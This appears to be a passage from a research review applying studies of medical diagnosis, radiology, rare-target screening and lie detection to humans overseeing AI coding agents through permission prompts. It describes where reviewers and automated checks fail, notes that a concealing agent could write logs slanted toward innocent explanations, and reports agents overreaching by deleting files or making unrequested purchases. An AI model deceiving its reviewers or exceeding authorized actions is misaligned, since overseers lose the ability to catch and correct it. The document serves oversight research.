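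Researchers can also compare each doctor's quick answers with the same doctor's slow ones. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) did this with 117 residents in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*. The residents took 115 seconds on average to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 to reach a wrong one. Hard cases both take longer and produce more errors, so this difference doesn't show that speed made the residents more accurate.

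Staal and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the whole difference, because the residents were poor judges of their own performance. They base this on a comparison between residents, in which average confidence was almost unrelated to average accuracy. But when each resident's own cases were compared, confidence was about 12 points higher, on a scale of 100, for the cases the resident got right, and the residents rated those cases as less complex. The residents could evidently tell their easier cases from their harder ones to some extent, so difficulty remains the most likely explanation.

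In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a checklist called SLOW, which gives more guidance than an instruction to take care. It asks doctors how sure they are, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. Doctors and medical students were randomized to solve ten cases with or without the checklist, and each case was written to trigger a bias. Those with the checklist solved an average of 2.8 cases correctly, compared with 3.1 for those without it.

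The checklist also failed to slow people down. Its users took about 25 minutes in total and the others about 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some users clicked through the prompts. Only 76 of the 300 people they recruited gave usable answers, but even with so few, the upper end of the confidence interval is a gain of only about half a case in ten. In separate interviews, doctors who tried the checklist felt that it made them more thoughtful and accurate, so organizations have reason to distrust such impressions when choosing a review procedure.

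Hartigan and colleagues point to another checklist, for surgical safety, that reduced complications and deaths in hospital. Surgical teams use such a list to confirm specific facts, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Doctors using SLOW instead ask themselves whether they have thought enough, and a doctor who is confidently wrong can honestly answer yes.

### Making doctors list the evidence against their first answer

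A first idea can affect how a doctor reads everything that follows. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 12 cases to 58 medical students and told them to work quickly. Some versions contained a striking but misleading detail, such as earlier prostate cancer in a patient who actually had cirrhosis of the liver. When the detail came at the start, accuracy fell from 27% to 11%, and the students spent about 11% less time per word on the case. Al Essa and colleagues interpret this as premature closure, in which a person accepts an early explanation and stops weighing others. But accuracy also fell, to 17%, when the detail came at the end, and reading time did not change significantly there, so hurried reading can be only part of the explanation.

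Structured reflection is a procedure meant to make doctors reconsider their first diagnosis. The doctor writes that diagnosis down, then lists the findings in the case that support it, those that contradict it, and those that should be present if it were correct but are missing. The doctor then proposes alternatives, makes the same lists for each, ranks all the diagnoses and chooses one. The procedure requires the doctor to look for evidence against the first diagnosis, whereas a doctor told only to be thorough could spend the extra time confirming it.

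In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede, van Gog and colleagues tested the procedure on 36 medical residents in Rotterdam. The residents first judged whether the diagnoses given for six cases were right. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different causes. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alike cases and 2.19 on the others, and they often gave the diagnosis they had recently seen. When they went through the look-alike cases again using structured reflection, their score rose to 2.03, which closed about three-quarters of the gap.

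This is the best-known evidence that deliberation can correct intuitive errors, but it has weaknesses. Reflection always came second, and no group reviewed the cases again without the reflection procedure, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the case again. The study had only 18 residents in each year. The first-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring higher on the look-alike cases (2.03 against 1.42), though reflection raised their score as well. Staal and colleagues tried to induce the bias in 117 residents with the same method and found no significant effect.

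Other experiments have reproduced the bias, so it is probably real but depends on the cases and the doctors. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about a disease and diagnosed patients six hours later. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that superficially resembled the disease they had read about, and 0.70 on cases that resembled one they had not read about.

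*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) is a meta-analysis of 29 experiments with reflection procedures, checklists and similar aids, covering 2,732 participants. The average gain in accuracy was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29) after excluding three experiments that trained people with the tool beforehand. That would lift an average doctor to about the 58th percentile of doctors working without a tool. The gain is worth having if the tool takes little time and effort, but it is much smaller than one would expect if fast thinking caused most errors and analysis reliably corrected them.

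### Reflection without the necessary knowledge

The same procedure can fail to improve accuracy. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) randomized 186 students either to give a first impression of four cases or to complete a reflection table with two or six alternative diagnoses. Students who gave only a first impression were right 47% of the time. Those who reflected gave the right final answer 42% of the time with two alternatives and 41% with six. The differences were not significant. Across both tables, students changed 30 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 40 right diagnoses to wrong ones.

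The tables also point to a possible reason. The correct diagnosis was on the student's list in about 70% of cases, but in more than a quarter of all cases the student listed it and then chose another. These students could think of the alternatives but could not tell which one the evidence favored. Lambe and colleagues suggest instead that novices already reason analytically when they give a "first impression", so they gain less from being made to do it. Both explanations may be true. Students do sometimes benefit from reflection. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, they diagnosed skin lesions more accurately after reflecting, although their confidence barely changed and did not match their accuracy any better.

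If doctors err because they don't know what separates one disease from another, teaching them this should protect them even when nobody tells them to reflect. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tested this with 91 residents in Brazil in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*. In a two-hour exercise, the residents compared diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhea, listed the features that distinguish them, and checked their lists against those of experts. A week later, the researchers showed them a case meant to mislead them on similar-looking cases that followed. On those later cases, residents who had practiced on the relevant diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, and the others scored 0.24. The exercise made no significant difference when no misleading case had come first.

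Mamede and Goeijenbier's team found a similar pattern in 62 medical residents in Rotterdam without teaching them anything. They measured knowledge by giving each resident two seconds to decide whether a symptom belonged to a disease. In the four cases meant to mislead them, the more knowledgeable half wrongly gave the diagnosis they had recently seen 0.35 times on average, and the less knowledgeable half did so 0.97 times. Both groups took about 79 seconds per case, so the more knowledgeable residents did not avoid the error by thinking longer. The study did not assign knowledge at random, and these residents may have differed in other ways, but the Brazilian trial makes it more plausible that knowledge was the cause.

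*Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2024) goes further and argues that errors come from lack of access to the right knowledge, not from faulty processing. That seems too strong. The misled residents in Brazil lost accuracy because of what they had just read, which is a bias by any ordinary definition, and the residents in the 2010 experiment improved on reflection without learning any new facts. Structured reflection helps doctors recall facts they know but might otherwise overlook, but it cannot supply facts they never learned.

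Teaching the procedure in advance also doesn't seem to be enough. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, residents in general practice studied examples of structured reflection and explained the steps on video. One to three weeks later, without a prompt to use it, they raised no more contradictory evidence and were no more accurate than a control group. This may be because residents were already reflecting on these difficult cases, but the successful experiments all had the doctor go through the steps while diagnosing, or taught facts about particular diseases.

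### First and final moves in chess

Researchers can score chess decisions without a panel of experts because a strong program can evaluate any move. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) asked players to think aloud while they looked for the best move in tactical positions. They used a program to compare the first move each player mentioned with the move the player finally chose. The final moves were better on average for both experts and weaker players, on both easy and difficult problems.

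The first move a player mentions may not be the one that player would make under time pressure, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of thinking. The result is still striking, because chess meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition about as well as any activity does. Time helps more in chess than in diagnosis, probably because a player can work out new facts from the board. Following a line of moves can reveal that a promising attack loses the queen. A doctor with a one-page description and no tests to order soon runs out of new information.

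Extra time is less useful when a familiar idea directs the search. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave expert chess players positions with two winning solutions, one well known and one shorter but less familiar. Players who found the familiar solution sincerely reported that they were looking for a better one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. This influence of a first idea on the later search is called the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set.

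A companion paper, *Inflexibility of experts*, estimated that the familiar solution reduced experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least susceptible, which fits the medical finding that knowledge protects against a misleading first idea.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies face the same problem, and some teach a formal remedy. Richards Heuer, who worked at the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to stop analysts from collecting support for a favored explanation. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the items of evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. An item that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst tries to disprove the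 explanations and prefers the one with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem whose correct probabilities they could calculate. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favor information that supports an existing belief), and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. In a related paper, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami report that analysts who used no particular method were slightly more accurate than those who used this one.

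One trial with an artificial problem is not enough to establish whether the method is useful on a real case that lasts for months. But the table has a flaw that could produce such results. Suppose one item of evidence is twice as likely under the first explanation as under the second, and another is fifty times as likely under the second as under the first. The second item should count for much more, but a table that only marks evidence as consistent or inconsistent can give them equal weight. The table also leaves out how likely each explanation was to begin with. A person with good informal judgment may account for both the strength of the evidence and these starting likelihoods, then lose that information by filling in the table. Structured reflection can have the same problem if the doctor counts the findings in each column without weighing them.

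Mandel and colleagues had more success with arithmetic that required no extra deliberation from the analysts. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%.

### Lessons for reviewing AI behavior

Reminding people who review an AI agent's actions to be careful will probably do little. A form where they must enter specific evidence is more likely to help, particularly if they must also list what should be there but is missing. In the case of the deleted branches, for example, the reviewer would have to write down which words in the user's request cover the shared server, and would find none. Reviewers should see the form when they are making the decision, since the residents who learned structured reflection did not apply it unprompted. For training, the Brazilian experiment suggests pairing actions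 that look alike, such as deleting a local branch and deleting a remote one, and having reviewers name the features that make only one acceptable.

Asking reviewers to reflect on every case could lower their accuracy. Suppose a reviewer's first verdict is right 95 times in 100. A second look that corrected half of the five wrong verdicts would still lower accuracy if it overturned more than about 2.6% of the right ones, and Lambe's students overturned roughly a fifth of theirs. The second look may still be worthwhile if it mostly turns approvals into blocks, because a missed deletion can do far more harm than an unnecessary interruption.

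Reflection should therefore be selective, as Steven Pauker and John Wong argued in an editorial on the 2010 experiment (Reuters Health, 2010, *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*). They noted that nobody had shown how to tell when a mental shortcut is about to mislead. Doctors' own sense of needing help is a weak sign of error. In Staal's experiment, residents wanted to consult further resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, but the difference was not significant. A fixed rule, such as requiring the form for any action that is hard to reverse, does not depend on the reviewer noticing a problem.

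Giving reviewers more to reason about should also make extra time more useful. A reviewer who can run the agent's code or look up who uses a branch is closer to the chess player than to the doctor with a written case. The eye-movement experiment suggests that a reviewer who has already found an innocent explanation may go on examining only the evidence that bears on it, so a colleague who has not heard that explanation may be a better choice for the second look.

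All of these experiments used problems with known answers, and in the medical ones the description usually contained everything needed for the diagnosis. Researchers chose the misleading details, which did not change in response to the doctor's method. An AI agent that is hiding something may write the logs and explanations that the reviewer uses to list the evidence. It can supply plausible evidence for the innocent explanation and leave out evidence against it. A reviewer who weighs that list correctly will then approve the action with more confidence than before.

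## Experiments on finding rare or concealed signs

Someone overseeing an AI agent mostly reads work with nothing wrong in it and has to notice the exception, which the agent may have hidden. The diagnosis experiments tested a different task, since every patient had some disease and the doctor had to name it. The closest human experiments test radiologists looking for cancer, screeners looking for weapons, and people judging whether a speaker is lying. Misses may increase because people become less able to tell bad cases from harmless ones (a lower d′) or because they need more evidence before raising an alarm (a higher threshold). The threshold is easier to correct, because an organization can shift it by changing what reviewers expect or how it rewards them.

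### What experts see in a fraction of a second

Radiologists sometimes feel that an image is abnormal before they find anything wrong in it. Flash experiments test this feeling by showing an image too briefly for a deliberate search. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine ran an early one with chest X-rays in 1975. Their radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities in a fifth of a second, with a d′ of about 1, according to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*.

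Evans, Haygood, Cooper and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, found a similar d′ for radiologists viewing mammograms (breast X-rays). When asked to locate the abnormality, the radiologists did no better than chance. They could often identify a cancer case from an image of the other breast, without seeing the tumor. The most likely explanation is a signal spread across the whole image. People without training cannot detect cancer cases from the same glimpse, so the ability must come from experience.

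A d′ of 1 is far too low for screening. With the threshold midway between the two bell curves, a radiologist would catch 69% of cancers and wrongly flag 31% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, three of them with cancer, the radiologist would find two cancers and raise about 309 false alarms. Radiologists who read mammograms in the normal way reach a d′ of about 2.5 to 3.

*Lung lesions* (Oestmann, Greene and colleagues, 1988) measured how much extra viewing time helps radiologists find lung cancer. At a false-positive rate of 20%, they found 30% of subtle cancers in a quarter of a second and 74% with unlimited time. For obvious cancers, the figures were 70% and 98%. Because the false-positive rate is the same throughout, the gain is in discrimination. By the formula, d′ rises from about 0.3 to 1.5 for subtle cancers and from 1.4 to 2.9 for obvious ones. As in chess, extra time can turn up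 new facts. A radiologist who keeps looking can see parts of the image that the first glance missed, and an overseer who reads a long transcript to the end can find information that a quick look would miss.

Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer* that radiologists can sense abnormality in mammograms taken before any visible sign of the disease. In a later experiment, *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, radiologists again detected a general signal of abnormality, and removing the time limit on the first impression made no dramatic difference. Untrained people did no better than chance, even with unlimited viewing time.

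These impressions vary from one occasion to the next, however. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists glimpsed the same mammograms twice. Only 13 met the minimum standard for agreeing with their own earlier impressions, and agreement between radiologists was poor. But *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* compared 19 radiologists' half-second impressions with their normal readings and concluded that the impressions add evidence that detailed inspection misses. Only 19 of the 60 cases had cancer. If the result holds up, a reviewer should write down a first impression before the detailed reading, and look again if the reading doesn't explain it.

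### Rare targets

Most laboratory search experiments put a target in half of the images. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner made targets rare, and people missed a much larger share of them, even though they could look at each image as long as they liked. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that in such experiments, rarity alone has raised the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

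Wolfe's team later tested newly trained airport screeners, as Hopkin describes in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners searched five sets of images, and banned objects were rare in all but the fourth. The screeners became better at finding the objects in that set, and the improvement carried over to the last one.

The best evidence from real work is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). The researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a large teaching hospital. They spread these over nine months, so the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where the share was 50%.

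| | Clinic (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′, by the formula | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

A higher threshold explains only part of the gap, although Evans and colleagues expected rarity to act mainly on the threshold. A radiologist with the laboratory d′ who raised the threshold until the false-positive rate fell to 20% would miss about 17% of the cancers, compared with the 30% missed in the clinic. Discrimination may therefore also have been worse in the clinic, although with so few cases the difference in d′ could be due to chance. The settings also differed in ways besides rarity. Radiologists in the laboratory did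 not have to call healthy women back for more tests after a false positive, and this alone might have lowered their threshold.

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 laboratory comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity raised the threshold for reporting a target by about 1.8 standard deviations. It had no reliable effect on d′, the measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets. Professionals' thresholds rose about as much as novices'. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average. Most of the experiments put targets in 2% to 5% of images, but dangerous actions by an AI agent are probably much rarer.

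Raising the threshold for flagging rare events can be sensible. If a share p of cases is bad and a miss is k times as harmful as a false alarm, reviewers minimize expected harm by flagging a case when the evidence is more than (1 − p)/(pk) times as likely to appear in a bad case as in a harmless one. When both errors are equally harmful, this threshold is 1 if half the cases are bad and 99 if one in a hundred is. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the threshold at 1% falls back to 1. Reviewers who adjust for rarity but not for the greater harm of a miss will therefore approve too many cases.

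Most of the evidence suggests that haste doesn't explain why people miss rare targets, although people who rarely find anything do tend to answer "nothing there" quickly. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier (2010) quotes an abstract about a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. False alarms rose, as a lower threshold would predict, but people did not speed up their very frequent "target present" answers. Wolfe's team also tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts of common targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without it. This also increased false alarms. Caruso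 and colleagues cite one experiment in which a forced delay reduced the shift, so haste may contribute in some tasks.

Telling people after every image whether they had been right made the shift about one standard deviation larger, presumably because they kept hearing that nothing had been there. An organization that plants test cases should therefore avoid confirming every correct approval, since those confirmations would mostly teach reviewers how rare problems are. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, however, feedback that exaggerated people's misses reversed the usual shift.

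People who get no feedback can start to apply a vague category more broadly when examples of it become rarer. In experiments by David Levari and colleagues, people sorted items that varied along a continuous scale, and as one category became rarer, they began to include borderline items in it. "Overeager" is also a vague category, so people reviewing better-behaved agents might start to flag steps they used to accept.

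People also adjust separately to how rare each kind of target is. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who catches careless deletions every week could still miss the year's only attempt to copy passwords.

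### Long watches and unexpected objects

Detection also gets worse the longer people keep watch. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half hour, a decline called the vigilance decrement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in such tasks last only a moment, whereas a screening image stays until the expert moves on. Overseeing an agent can resemble screening if the agent waits for approval before it acts, and Mackworth's task if it doesn't.

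The decline can occur because watchers raise their threshold for reporting a signal as they learn how rare signals are, or because their attention lapses and they fail to notice some signals, which lowers d′. Raja Parasuraman concluded in 1979 that d′ falls mainly when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. Someone who watches a fast stream of commands while remembering what the user authorized faces both conditions. Bursts of planted cases might correct a threshold that has drifted, but lapses of attention call for shorter shifts or a slower stream.

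People can also overlook something large because they are looking for something else, an effect called inattentional blindness. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Each scan was a stack of 100 to 500 images with about ten nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan, and 20 of the 24 did not report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them looked straight at it.

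The radiologists were not trying to decide whether the scan contained a gorilla, so neither a lower d′ nor a higher threshold describes this failure well. The gorilla was also dark, while nodules are bright, so an efficient search for nodules would tend to filter it out. None of the novices noticed it, which suggests that experience helps a little, but *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that expertise can also increase the blindness. A gorilla is not a realistic finding in a lung scan, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers similar experiments in which the unexpected objects included a large breast mass. It adds that finding one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice others.

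Inattentional blindness is as much a risk in careful work as in quick work. The radiologists searched the images methodically, but only for nodules. Likewise, a reviewer with a checklist of forbidden actions could overlook a harm that is not on the list. Ending the checklist with an open question about anything unexpected would take little effort, although Drew and colleagues did not test such a prompt.

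### Detecting lies

A liar tries to remove the signs that an observer might use. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who judged, without training or special aids, whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time, while guessing would have scored 50%. They recognized 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, which gives a d′ of about 0.2, compared with about 1 for radiologists after a half-second glimpse.

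These figures also show a tendency to believe people. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the figures, given that half of the statements in such experiments are usually lies. If most statements outside the laboratory are honest, the same tendency would make people right more often there, but they would still miss about half of the lies.

A shortage of valid cues explains much of the failure. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 88 behaviors, on which liars and truth tellers typically differed by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Kahneman and Klein's first condition for trusting intuition is therefore not met. People also use poor cues. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence, which a fluent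 language model is unlikely to give.

Some psychologists have argued that people do better when they don't deliberate. Marc-André Reinhard and colleagues (2013) had people watch true and false statements, then distracted some of them with another task before asking for a verdict. Across five experiments, the distracted people were more accurate than those who had deliberated. In one experiment, they seemed to use five cues, four of them valid, while the other groups each seemed to use two invalid cues. *Can lies be detected unconsciously?* repeated the basic experiment with an improved control group and found no significant advantage for the distracted people. Even if the effect were real, it would be weak evidence about quick judgment, because the distracted people gave their verdicts after a delay.

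Stel and colleagues (2020) found that distrust made people worse at recognizing honest statements, and suggested that deliberation hampers this recognition while intuition may help it. In a reply, *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Timothy Levine accepts that distrust has this effect but doubts that false beliefs about cues explain much of it. Levine also notes that warning people about deception makes them less inclined to believe others. Such a warning raises the threshold for believing a statement, which would be enough to make people reject more honest statements whether they relied on intuition or deliberation.

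Verschuere and colleagues got better results by telling people what to look for. Truthful accounts of a recent event tend to contain more detail than invented ones. In the first four of their nine studies, people who judged freely whether accounts were true did no better than chance. Others rated only how detailed or how checkable each account was, and gave clearly higher ratings to the true accounts. In two of these studies, the researchers averaged the ratings for each account and applied a cut-off taken from the other study. The detail ratings classified 65% to 67% of accounts correctly, compared with 50% to 52% for free judgments. Ratings of how much a speaker looked away barely distinguished liars from truth tellers, so the choice of cue was essential.

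Verschuere and colleagues conclude that one good cue can be better than many. In their last study, people who used detail alone were right 66% of the time, compared with 59% for those using detail and three other cues. But those who used detail alone also had an explicit rule for turning their rating into a verdict. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people, some of whom used detail without the rule. Accuracy was 67% for detail with the rule, 62% for detail without it, and 64% for the four cues. So most of the benefit seems to come from the rule, which fits the older finding that a formula outperforms the experts whose judgments it copies. Rating one named feature against a cut-off is also more like using a checklist than following a hunch.

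Detail is a risky cue when liars know about it, and a language model can easily add any amount of it. The liars in these studies were following instructions, and Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that people with more at stake might embellish their lies. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, telling observers to look for detail cut the share who recognized a deceptive interviewee from 43% to 23%, although this may reflect how convincing that one interviewee was.

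Checkable detail is more promising for AI oversight. When people rated only how verifiable an account was, for example through a security camera or a card payment, their ratings classified 69% to 70% of accounts correctly. An overseer can also carry out the check. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* found that knowing the right cues helped people slightly in recognizing truths but did not help them recognize lies, and it suggests questioning that lets investigators compare statements with independent evidence. For an AI agent, that evidence would include records the agent cannot edit.

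### Effects of style and effects of working conditions

The flash experiments and the gorilla experiment concern the style of judgment. People who glance at an image can tell that something is wrong with it as a whole but miss most subtle lesions, while people who search methodically find more of the lesions but can overlook whatever they aren't looking for. Rarity and fatigue are conditions of work, and more deliberation does not dependably remedy either. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect of rarity between searches limited to less than six seconds and searches with no time limit. Lie detection is hard mainly because valid cues are lacking, so a reviewer can think longer about an agent's account and still have nothing in it to reason from.

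Some of these conditions do not affect automated monitors. A probe with a fixed threshold is not subject to fatigue, and it flags the same score whether the last real alarm was an hour or a year ago. But the people who read its alarms do adjust to rarity. If 111 of every 112 alarms are false, as in the earlier example, they will learn to expect the next one to be false.

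## People approving and reviewing the work of AI agents

People often supervise coding agents through permission prompts. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, the program pauses and displays the proposed action, and the user approves or rejects it. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, nearly all for harmless actions. The job resembles baggage screening, except that the developer is also doing other work.

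### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published the largest experiment on permission prompts in August 2026. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Claude Code's automated check also evaluated the same commands.

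| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the check stopped 89% (937). Together they stopped 943. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, rather than six. The commands that got past the check were probably also the ones that looked least alarming to people.

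Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length. Testers may have raised their threshold for rejecting a command as they saw more harmless prompts, or they may have stopped reading. Part of the drop could also be due to which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

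Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the testers, so it is unclear whether they missed dangerous commands because they were reluctant to reject prompts or because they were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at the same rate, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, slightly below that of radiologists who see an image for half a second. At that sensitivity, they would have had to reject about 22% of the harmless commands to stop half of the dangerous ones.

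Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were also working in code that was not theirs, so a mistake would not have hurt them. Developers who know which files matter, and would lose them by making a mistake, might do better. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

A more basic limit is that someone who approves a command out of habit, without reading it, has neither matched it to a learned pattern nor reasoned about it. The experiment is strong evidence that a stream of prompts does not produce real review, but it does not measure what an experienced engineer would catch by reading each command carefully. Habit formed during the session can't fully explain the misses, though, because testers already missed about 83% of the commands early on.

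### Approval rates and harm in ordinary use

In Anthropic's usage records, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Careful reviewers could also have a high approval rate, because if one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they evidently read some proposals and push back. However, a plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, and many rejections probably concern the approach rather than any danger.

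Many users skip the approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns them off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check on the agent's actions.

Anthropic also compared harm under the two arrangements, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automated ones. The rate was higher in the manually approved sessions at every level of severity.

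The comparison agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and people may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flags automated sessions for more trivial reasons, their rate of serious harm will look lower even if just as much harm occurs.

Developers describe their own habits more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about prompts, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This would be a sensible use of recognition, because a familiar warning sign prompts a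 closer reading. It fails if people stop looking for the sign, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

Careful review of an agent's code does not guarantee careful review of its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not significant. Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise, that professionals can be expert at some tasks in their field but not others, would predict this.

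Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve freely may have seen more go wrong, since awareness is unlikely to make people careless.

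Developers who inspected diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four types of risky action without reading them, including destructive commands. These findings rely on self-reports, and developers who inspect diffs may be more careful in general, but a diff does give the reviewer something specific to check.

### Approving actions without enough information

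An approval prompt may not contain the information the user needs to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, permits whatever the script contains. Studying the command for longer would not reveal a deletion inside the script, so the reviewer has to open the file.

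Yan (2026) removed this obstacle in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* by describing every action in plain language. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these seven. Nearly everyone allowed one of them, a call to the airport, and people blocked 68% of the other six.

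That is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The plain descriptions probably helped, but people also made only 18 decisions, and 39% of the actions were overreaching, so they had no chance to get used to approval being almost always right.

In a second group, a language model reviewed the actions first and sent only the doubtful ones to the person. It flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people approved 46% of them. Some of these approvals may have been real consent, since someone who wants a lounge pass can authorize it on the spot. Even so, an accurate first stage gives little protection if the person approves what it flags. The prompts described each action in the same neutral terms for every group, so telling people why the model had flagged an action might have helped.

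A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only 40% of the overreach. Yan recruited some of its members later, so the assignment was not fully random, but the result suggests that people may not act as cautiously as the rules they set beforehand would imply.

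### Making people think before they accept AI advice

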